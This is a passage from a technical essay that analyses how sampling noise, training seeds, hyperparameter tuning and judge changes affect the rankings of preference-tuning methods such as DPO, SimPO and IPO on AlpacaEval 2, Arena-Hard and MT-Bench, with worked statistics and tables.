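|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
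| 1 point | 46% | 42% |
| 2 points | 35% | 24% |
| 3 points | 22% | 10% |
| 5 points | 6% | 1% |

For a 1-point gap, for example, the unpaired probabilities are 0.66 and 0.63, so the formula gives $0.66 \times 0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.34$, or about 46%. Pairing barely reduces the risk for gaps this small, but it cuts the risk to about a sixth of its unpaired level for a 5-point gap.

### Which SimPO swaps noise can explain

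If the true order of two methods is the same on both benchmarks, a swap means at least one benchmark shows the wrong order. Noise therefore has to explain only one of the two gaps, and it most easily explains the one that is smaller relative to its standard error. The table applies this to six pairs from Meng and colleagues. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 and uses the win-or-loss formula in place of the missing standard errors on length-controlled win rates. A positive gap means the first method is ahead.

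| Pair | Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 gap | In standard errors | Arena-Hard gap | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO and IPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 6.9 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| SimPO and CPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.3 | 5.3 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| DPO and IPO | Llama-3-8B (base) | 3.8 | 2.9 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| R-DPO and ORPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.8 | 1.8 | −4.7 | −2.7 |
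| DPO and CPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.0 | 2.0 | −6.3 | −3.6 |
| R-DPO and CPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.5 | 2.3 | −6.5 | −3.7 |

Noise easily explains the first three swaps, because their Arena-Hard gaps are about one standard error or less. It is a weaker explanation for the next two and a poor one for the swap between R-DPO and CPO. If those two methods were equally good on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, R-DPO would lead by as much as it does only about 1% of the time.

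This last swap is the only one of the 38 in the paper's main table where both gaps exceed 1.96 standard errors, though DPO and CPO come very close. With the smaller standard errors that Meng and colleagues published, about ten swaps meet that threshold.

Sampling noise can explain a swap without explaining the whole disagreement. SimPO's lead over CPO differs by 9.9 points between the two benchmarks, about four standard errors. SimPO may be better on both kinds of prompt, but its true advantage is almost certainly much smaller on Arena-Hard's prompts.

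### Why observed gaps mislead

The gap in a published table already contains noise, so using it as $d$ in the disagreement formula can underestimate how many swaps noise causes. Suppose two methods are equally good, so that the benchmarks disagree half the time. The first benchmark will still show some gap between them. If we treat that gap as the true one on both benchmarks, and the two benchmarks have equal errors, then $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average of $2p(1-p)$ is then one third, so we would estimate that noise swaps a third of such pairs when it actually swaps half.

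Using each benchmark's own gap is no better, because the result mostly reflects the disagreement already observed. For SimPO and CPO, it gives $p_1$ close to 1 and $p_2$ of about 0.19, so the chance of disagreement is about 81%.

A similar mistake is to expect 95% of future results to fall inside an observed 95% interval. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this among common misreadings. A repeat of the benchmark with the same number of new prompts has its own sampling error, so its result would fall inside the original interval only about 83% of the time.

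### An estimate for the whole table

We can estimate how much the methods really differ as a group. On each benchmark, the variance of the observed scores across methods is the variance from real differences plus the variance from noise, so subtracting the expected noise variance leaves the real variance. Dividing this by the observed variance gives the benchmark's real share. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, the correlation $\rho$ between their scores should be the square root of the product of their real shares. For normally distributed scores, the expected swap rate is then $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

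For the Mistral-7B base model, the eight methods other than SimPO have a variance of 6.4 on AlpacaEval 2, of which about 0.7 is noise when the correlation between methods is 0.5. On Arena-Hard the variance is 2.2, again with about 0.7 from noise. The real shares are 0.89 and 0.70, so $\rho$ is 0.79 and the expected swap rate is 21%, or 5.9 of the 28 pairs. Repeating this for each starting model gives:

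| Starting model | Expected swaps from noise, correlation 0.5 | Expected swaps from noise, correlation 0 | Actual swaps in 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.8 | 7.1 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 5.9 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 6.6 | 9.6 | 19 |
| Total | 20.7 | 30.3 | 37 |

For three of the four starting models, noise alone would produce between 14 and 21 swaps, and the paper's results contain 18. Noise could therefore explain the swaps for those three models, although the calculation can't rule out another explanation. With the narrower published errors and a correlation of 0.5, the expected total for all four models falls to about 13, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of the errors on Arena-Hard scores.

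Mistral-7B-Instruct has more swaps than noise alone would be expected to produce under any of these assumptions. Even two unrelated rankings of eight methods would average only 14 swaps, with a standard deviation of about 4. Noise weakens the agreement between benchmarks but doesn't turn it into systematic disagreement. Ranking the methods by raw win rate leaves 7 swaps, about as many as noise would produce, so response length is a more promising explanation for the rest.

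### Testing many pairs at once

Nine methods make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, a test at the 5% level would find a significant difference in 1.8 pairs on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 3.2 for 36 pairs and to 3.6 for all 144 pairs in the SimPO paper. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies the full correction to the smallest p-value, divides by one test fewer for each one after that, and stops at the first that isn't significant.

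The clearest swap in the table, between R-DPO and CPO, doesn't pass the corrected threshold because their AlpacaEval 2 gap is only 2.3 standard errors. The benchmarks may still disagree, because correction reduces false alarms by making every difference harder to confirm, including real ones. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the total number of swaps is better evidence than any single pair.

A paper that only compares its new method with eight others needs eight tests, and the threshold for each is 2.7 standard errors. SimPO's 4.8-point lead over R-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 exceeds that threshold for Mistral-7B-Instruct, at 3.0 standard errors, but its 3.6-point lead for Llama-3-8B-Instruct falls short, at 2.1.

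### Prompt noise and generation noise

So far, "noise" has meant everything that makes a score vary from prompt to prompt. Wang separates it into prompt noise, which comes from the choice of prompts, and generation noise, which comes from the model writing a different response each time. Averaging over several responses per prompt reduces only generation noise.

In Wang's comparisons between models, generation noise was usually the larger part of the noise, so averaging over repeated generations can help a lot. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect differences as small as about 11 points, a paired comparison 8, and a paired comparison with averaging 2 to 4.

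Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on MT-Bench, where the variance between questions was almost six times the variance between responses for the 7-billion-parameter model. The results don't conflict, because they measured one model's score, and much of the question variance would cancel in a paired comparison. Some of the remaining variation comes from the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in its single-answer grades to noise within the same question.

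Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model's responses nearly deterministic, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples. Meng and colleagues sampled responses for AlpacaEval 2 at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.9, but for Arena-Hard they used the benchmark's default of always taking the most probable next token. Averaging over repeated responses would therefore reduce noise on AlpacaEval 2 but hardly at all on Arena-Hard.

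The choice of prompts can't explain the 9 swaps between the SimPO and γ-PO papers on Arena-Hard, because both used the same 500 prompts. The swaps must come from retraining, new responses or new verdicts. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) separates test-set noise from variation between training runs. The errors calculated here include only test-set noise.

### Clustered prompts and small tests

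The formula assumes that prompts are independent. If they come in groups of $V$ related prompts, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (V-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between scores within a group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with math problems generated from templates. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

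The benchmarks here should be affected much less. Arena-Hard draws two prompts per topic, so even a within-topic correlation of 0.5 would widen the errors by only 22%. Comparing methods depends on the within-topic correlation of their score differences, which may be lower. MT-Bench's questions are grouped by category, but a new version would presumably keep the same mix of categories. Qiu found that the ordinary intervals were wide enough again when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels stayed fixed.

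The normal approximation is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. Nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The normal approximation is worst near 0% and 100%. For one win in 80 prompts, its interval runs from −1.2% to 3.7%, and for no wins the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0.2% to 6.7% for one win in 80. They deliberately don't give a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe.

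The math competitions used to test reasoning models have even fewer questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The variation was largest on two tests with 30 and 40 questions, where one question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. They advise averaging at least ten runs, which reduces the noise from randomly generated answers but doesn't make the questions more representative.

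### How many prompts a 1-point gap needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To detect a true gap of $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% level, a benchmark needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $v$ is the variance of the score difference on a single prompt. In Miller's example $v$ is 1/9, and a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. A 1-point gap would take nine times as many, about 8,700.

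Win-or-loss scores vary more. At win rates of around 30% and a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 0.21, and reliably detecting a 1-point gap requires about 16,500 prompts, 20 times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has. Without pairing, the number doubles to 33,000, while a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 6,600. At the original correlation of 0.5, the smallest gap that AlpacaEval 2 can reliably detect is 4.5 points, and for Arena-Hard it is 5.7. Among the eight established methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, only 3 of 28 pairs are 4.5 points or more apart on AlpacaEval 2, and all three involve IPO.

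Someone who only wants to pick the better method can accept a lower standard. Ranking two methods 1 point apart correctly 95% of the time takes about 5,700 prompts, which is still seven times as many as AlpacaEval 2 has.

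## Retraining under controlled conditions: seeds, tuning and model size

Retraining a model with the same method gives a different result depending on the seed, settings and software. Published tables don't separate these effects from the effect of the method, because most teams train their own models with their own code. A few recent studies have retrained models with several methods using shared code and data, which makes it easier to see how much of a score is due to the method.

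### Eight algorithms at four model sizes

Li made about 240 training runs in one codebase, keeping everything except the algorithm as similar as possible. The runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The main score was the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems answered correctly, so scoring did not require a judge.

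| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (a form of GRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

(Two other forms of GRPO did worse than SGRPO at both sizes, and one of them collapsed to nearly zero at 0.5B.)

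Among SFT, KTO, DPO and SimPO, SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7B. The order of all four methods reverses between 3B and 7B, which Li attributes to model size. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but at 3B, SFT, DPO and SimPO ranked in the same order with LoRA as with full training.

Answer format matters too. The scores above count an answer only if it appears in the requested format. A more flexible scorer also accepts answers in other formats, and it raises the untrained 3B model from 10.7% to 62.9%. The 3B column therefore mostly measures formatting. Flexible scoring also changes the order at 7B:

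| Method at 7B | Strict scoring (rank) | Flexible scoring (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 (1) | 81.0 (4) |
| DPO | 83.9 (2) | 85.0 (1) |
| IPO | 81.4 (3) | 83.1 (2) |
| KTO | 80.2 (4) | 82.5 (3) |
| SFT | 76.4 (5) | 80.3 (5) |

Under strict scoring, SimPO rises from last of the five methods at 1.5B to first at 7B. Under flexible scoring, it is the worst of the four preference methods at both sizes, so changing only the scoring rule at 7B reverses its ranking against the other three. SFT leads at 1.5B and comes last at 7B under either rule.

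SimPO's poor results at the smaller sizes may also reflect Li's settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. In SimPO's loss, a training pair's gradient weight falls to half its maximum only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$. Here that gap is 5, which means the preferred response's tokens are about 150 times as probable on average. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used a ratio of 0.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model, as Meng and colleagues recommend. Li's results don't show how SimPO would have done at 1.5B with a ratio of 0.5.

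### The same models on other tests

Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Five of the ten pairs of models swap order between GSM8K and MATH, which gives a tau of 0. The five models are spread over 19 points on GSM8K, but their MATH scores all lie between 26.5% and 27.0%, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The changed order is therefore no evidence that the methods have different strengths.

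The results on three general reasoning tests are even closer. Li's six trained 1.5B models all average within 0.3 points of the untrained model's 59.3%. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter outside the training task. That may be true for training on grade-school math, which barely changed these scores and so left little room for the methods to differ. But these results are weak evidence about AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, because the preference data usually used for those comparisons covers a wide range of instructions and changes the scores.

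### Twenty variants of DPO

In a separate experiment, Li ran DPO and 19 alternatives five times each on the 1.5B model. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Li compared each alternative with DPO using a t-test and a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0026 (0.05/19). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but its 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant after correction (p = 0.013). Li estimates the effect of the loss function at about 1 point and advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO.

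The paper states that five seeds were enough to detect a 1-point effect with 80% power. They weren't. Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The standard error of the difference between their five-run averages is

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.26 \text{ points}$$

With ten runs in total, a p-value below 0.0026 requires an observed difference of about 4.3 standard errors, or 5.4 points. The true difference must be about 6.8 points to give an 80% chance of a p-value that low. Even if the standard deviation were known exactly, the true difference would still have to be 4.9 points.

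This test would detect a true 1-point lead over DPO about 1% of the time, and a true 4.1-point lead about a quarter of the time. Detecting a 1-point lead reliably would take about 120 runs per method. The null result rules out very large improvements at these settings, but not the gains of a few points that papers on new methods usually report. Without the correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1 to 7 points.

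The same table contains evidence that the variants do differ. Excluding the two lowest scorers, SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the remaining 18 methods have a variance of 5.8. If the methods were equally good, variation between runs would produce a variance of only about 1.1. A difference this large would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand experiments. Subtracting the noise leaves a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between methods. DPO ranks 12th of 20, so some alternatives may well beat it, but five runs are too few to tell which.

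### Seeds that changed nothing

Both calculations assume that the five runs of a method are independent, and many of them may not be. Li discovered after the experiments that PyTorch's DistributedSampler, the component that shuffles the training data, uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another value. Li's code didn't, so runs with different seeds saw the same data in the same order. Three DPO runs at 1.5B all scored exactly 51.18%. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at that size with three seeds each:

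| Method | Score with the bug | Three runs after the fix | Average after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 |

The order of the averages is the same as before, but single runs would not always reproduce it. KTO ranks above IPO in three of the nine possible pairings of their runs, and DPO ranks above KTO in two of nine. SimPO is last in every case.

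At 3B, Li's two corrected DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. The published standard deviation of 2.0 comes from dividing by the number of runs, while the usual formula for a sample gives 2.8. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs after the fix, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size is based on one effective training run of each method.

It is unclear what caused the spread in accuracy across the 100 runs. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss under all five seeds. The models always chose the most probable next token, so identical models should have given identical answers, as they did in the main experiment. Yet every method's accuracy varied, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points. For those 12 methods, the spread probably comes from the evaluation or an unrecorded difference between runs, not from the training seed.

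For each of these 12, all five scores come from the same training run, so averaging them doesn't remove the chance effect of that run's data order. SimPO's score with the bug was 2.3 points above the best of its three later runs, so this effect can be as large as the differences between most variants. That weakens both the evidence that the variants differ and the evidence that they don't.

### Seed variance on AlpacaEval 2

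Li's scores come from answer keys, and the variation may be larger or smaller when a judge does the scoring. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured this variation on AlpacaEval 2 while studying how to choose preference pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model on UltraFeedback with three methods, using five seeds for each. The last column applies the win-or-loss formula to 805 prompts.

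| Method | Average AlpacaEval 2 score | Standard deviation between seeds | Sampling error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| SimPO | 35.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| IPO | 38.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

For SimPO and IPO, retraining changes the score about twice as much as the choice of prompts does. Retraining changes DPO's score less, perhaps because DPO had raised the score by only 2.8 points. Melikidze and colleagues describe all three methods as highly stable, but that description fits their results on other tests better than those on AlpacaEval 2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, and a measured standard deviation of 3.6 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 2 to 10.

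IPO leads SimPO by 3.1 points on average. If that is the true gap, a team that trained one model with each method would find SimPO ahead about 27% of the time. The gap between DPO and the other two is far too large to be due to the seed, but it depends on the training pairs. When each pair combined a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, DPO scored almost 40%. IPO and SimPO scored much lower with that kind of data.

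Fixing the seed doesn't always make the result repeatable either. Five DPO runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, slightly more than the runs with different seeds. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences and other randomness in multi-GPU training. Li trained these methods on one GPU per run, which may be why those runs were identical.

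None of these studies measured the spread between seeds on Arena-Hard. If that spread is also 3.6 points, two papers that each train the same two methods once would disagree about which is better 47% of the time when the true gap is 1.5 points. The gaps between the top four methods in the SimPO and γ-PO papers are no larger than that, so retraining could easily explain why the two papers rank those methods in reverse order.

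Even when two benchmarks test the same checkpoint, a lucky training run may raise its score more on one than on the other. The SimPO runs that varied by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 varied by only 0.6 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. To find out how often this makes AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rank methods differently, researchers would need scores for the same set of seeds on both.

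The detailed results in *AlphaPO* (2025), which changes the shape of SimPO's reward, come from each method's best run. This favors methods whose scores vary more between runs. The best of three runs is on average 3.0 points above a method's mean when the standard deviation is 3.6, but only 0.5 points above it when it is 0.6.

### How large seed variance is elsewhere

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found even more variation when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They estimated the sampling error at ±3.4 points and the training variation at roughly twice that. No change to the data or the training recipe had changed the score as much as the seed did. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per version to confirm their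 largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points.

Nearly all of that variation comes from one bad run, in which the model failed to put its answer on the requested final line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. An occasional bad run is a different problem from a consistent variation of 4 points between runs, and three runs are too few to estimate how often bad ones occur. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that preference tuning is equally unstable.

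An average can also hide seed variance. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests how well models work out sequences of one to six physical events, includes two runs each of SimPO and KTO. The SimPO runs both score 57.2% overall, while the KTO runs score 47.8% and 50.3%. But on four-event questions the two KTO runs differ by 6.5 points, and on one-event questions which method scores higher depends on the runs compared. KTO is better at two and three events with either seed, and SimPO is better at four, five and six. SimPO's higher overall score therefore depends partly on the mix of questions.

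At the other extreme, *CARE* (2026) reports three training runs that each won exactly 45.0% of comparisons with GPT-4.1 on 300 prompts. Yorke's score moved by about a point when only the judge was rerun, so a spread of zero after retraining is surprising. Li's bug is another reason to check that the seeds took effect. The paper's main run, separate from these three, reached 47%.

Some differences between labs arise without any retraining. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computing clusters, and its scores on a 30-question math competition differed by up to 8 points. The effect should be much smaller on benchmarks with hundreds of prompts.

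### Tuning every method

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with eight methods using the same two steps, SFT on UltraChat and then preference tuning on UltraFeedback, and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, usually with three or four learning rates.

ORPO normally starts from a model that hasn't been through SFT and does both jobs at once, through the SFT term in its loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, using UltraFeedback for both steps:

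| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO without a separate SFT stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after SFT, keeping its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO after SFT, without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO after SFT | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Adding a separate SFT stage helps ORPO only if the SFT term is removed from its loss. In its original form, ORPO is far behind DPO on both benchmarks. With the separate stage and no SFT term, it is slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and still behind on Arena-Hard, so changing the training recipe makes the benchmarks disagree about which method is better. Meng and colleagues appear to have used the weakest version in the table, since they started from an SFT model and kept the SFT term. This may partly explain ORPO's low ranks in their results.

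Adding a constant $\beta$ to ORPO's loss and tuning $\beta$ raised the length-controlled win rate by another 3.5 points in the main set-up with Llama 3.1 8B. For ASFT, a related method, the gain was 8.3 points. These gains are larger than most gaps between neighboring methods in published tables, so unequal tuning could easily reorder the methods. But it would often reorder them on both benchmarks at once. In those cases, unequal tuning explains disagreements between papers better than disagreements between benchmarks.

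### What remains after tuning

The clearest remaining difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser. A pointwise loss pushes the winner up and the loser down separately. The Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 8B show the split:

| Pairwise method | Arena-Hard | Pointwise method | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
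| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

Every pairwise method also beats every pointwise method on AlpacaEval 2, and the same is true for Mistral 7B on both benchmarks. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the chance of a perfect split in the predicted direction by luck is 1 in 70. With Llama 3.2 3B the groups overlap. On a Reddit summarization task, seven of the eight methods win between 90% and 93% of comparisons, which leaves little room for any difference.

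Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity because they keep changing the scores of pairs the model already orders correctly. The model has spare capacity on easy tasks, and neither kind of loss does well on very hard ones, so the difference would appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. Their results fit this explanation, but they tested only a few combinations of model and task.

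Within the pairwise group, the two benchmarks still disagree:

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IPO | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimPO | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | IPO | 24.5 | 21.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 23.1 | 23.3 | 22.3 |

IPO leads on the length-controlled win rate with both models, while SimPO leads on Arena-Hard, so benchmarks can still disagree when methods share code and are extensively tuned. Sampling noise could explain IPO's leads of 0.5 and 1.5 points, but not SimPO's 6.4-point lead on Arena-Hard with Mistral. SimPO also leads on the raw win rate with both models, so the ranking swaps only after length correction.

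The study seems to have chosen each method's settings by its scores on the same benchmarks, which favors methods with more settings to try. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search covered 7 combinations for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA. If all the combinations were equally good and each score had a random error of 1 point, the best score would be too high by an average of 1.4 points with 7 combinations and 2.1 points with 36. NCA still finished near the bottom, so unequal searching can't explain why the pairwise methods won.

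The split between the groups also holds when each method's three best settings on Llama 3.1 8B are averaged, so it doesn't depend on one lucky run. The order of IPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 is much less certain than the split. The two methods differ by only 0.5 and 1.5 points, while Melikidze and colleagues found that either method's score varies by 3.6 points between seeds.

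## Judging the same models with a different judge

Retraining changes the models, so a more direct test of a benchmark keeps the models fixed and changes only the judge. *LSC-DPO* comes close to such a test. It reran Arena-Hard on the SFT model and eight of the tuned models that Meng and colleagues had released for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 replacing the retired GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It used both the v0.1 prompts and the hard prompts of v2.0.

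| Model | v0.1 in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo | v0.1 in 2026, GPT-4.1 | Change | v2.0 in 2026, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 26.4 | +23.1 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | +16.6 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | −3.3 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | +0.4 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | −2.7 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | −4.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | +1.6 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 0.7 |
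| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | +1.7 | 0.5 |

In 2024 all eight tuned models beat the SFT model, and in 2026 all eight lost to it. On the v0.1 prompts, 19 of the 36 pairs swap order between the two evaluations, giving a tau of −0.06. Eight of those swaps are between the SFT model and a tuned one. Among the tuned models alone, 11 of 28 pairs swap (39%), and 7 of the 11 involve CPO, which rises from last place to first.

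Without CPO and the SFT model, only 4 of 21 pairs (19%) swap. IPO, R-DPO and DPO reverse their order, as do KTO and ORPO. All of these gaps are under 3 points in both evaluations. Meng and colleagues repeat their scores in an appendix, but list CPO at 11.6% instead of 5.8%. Using the appendix scores reduces the total to 17 swaps, or 9 among the tuned models.

The two GPT-4.1 columns give almost the same ranking. SimPO and DPO swap places, IPO and R-DPO tie on v2.0, and the other 34 pairs keep their order. Changing the prompts and the baseline therefore mattered much less than whatever changed between 2024 and 2026. The change of judge is an obvious possible cause, but one team produced both columns, and a mistake in how it generated the answers could have affected both in the same way.

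### Why this doesn't isolate the judge

The SFT model's score is the main reason for doubt. A more lenient judge could raise it from 3.3% to 26.4%, but a more lenient judge should also raise the other scores, and seven of the nine moved by less than 4.5 points.

Pang and colleagues also tested the released checkpoints on Arena-Hard v0.1 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They report 3.9% for the SFT model, 14.4% for SLiC-HF and 20.4% for DPO. So two teams used the same judge model on the same checkpoint and got results 22 points apart. Something besides the judge model must differ, such as the generation settings, the prompt template or the code that turns verdicts into a score. The 2024 evaluation always took the most probable next token, but *LSC-DPO* doesn't give its settings for the retest.

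The AlpacaEval 2 results from Pang and colleagues suggest that a model's answers can change between tests. Their SFT model has a raw win rate of 10.2% and a length-controlled win rate of 3.7%. In 2024, the same model had a raw rate of 4.6% and a length-controlled rate of 6.2%, and it wrote the shortest answers of the ten models tested. Length control normally lowers the score of a model that writes long answers, so the SFT model probably wrote longer answers in the newer test. One possible cause is that it failed to stop at the end of its answers.

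Ignoring the SFT row is therefore safest. CPO's rise could have the same cause as the SFT model's, or it could come from the judge. A preference for long answers can't easily explain both rises, because CPO wrote the longest answers on Arena-Hard in 2024 and the SFT model wrote the shortest.

Isolating the judge's effect would require both judges to score the same stored answers, which is no longer possible because GPT-4 Turbo has been retired. The retest will be just as hard to repeat once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1. Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but the older version became unavailable on the cloud platform during the study. Benchmark maintainers could avoid this problem by having the old and new judges score the same answers before the old one shuts down.

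### One set of answers, two judges

The two sets of MT-Bench scores in the SimPO paper, one from GPT-4 Turbo and one from the older GPT-4, allow a better-controlled comparison, because the training runs and questions were the same. The reference answers that the judge sees for some questions may have changed too. Counting pairs among the nine methods gives:

| Starting model | Swap | Same order | Tied under at least one judge |
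|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7 | 19 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 9 | 21 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 27 | 77 | 40 |

The two judges disagree about which method is better in 27 of the 104 pairs that neither scores as a tie (26%). That rate is as high as the one between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in the same paper. But in 26 of the 27 disagreements, at least one judge scores the two methods only 0.1 or 0.2 points apart, so random variation in the grades could explain many of them. The exception is on the Llama-3-8B base model, where GPT-4 Turbo puts R-DPO ahead of KTO by 0.3 points and GPT-4 puts KTO ahead by the same margin.

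SimPO is involved in 9 of the 27 swaps, and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge that ranks it higher in all nine. Among pairs that both judges separate, the swap rate is 43% with SimPO and 22% without it. GPT-4 Turbo also judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so SimPO's lead on both may come partly from the shared judge. The GPT-4.1 retest is evidence against a large effect, since SimPO still beat every tuned model except CPO on the v0.1 prompts.

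### Running the same judge twice

Two judges can also disagree because each one's verdicts vary from run to run. This happens even at temperature zero, which should make a judge deterministic. Ayyagari suspects the cause is rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time, though the experiments don't test this.

Ayyagari had four judges evaluate ten models on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, repeating each evaluation ten times. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 4.9% of individual verdicts on Arena-Hard changed between runs. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

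These changes largely averaged out in Gemini's total scores. The same models finished at the top in all ten runs, and no model moved from beating the baseline to losing to it. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, adjacent in the middle of the ranking, swapped places in some runs. The two Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

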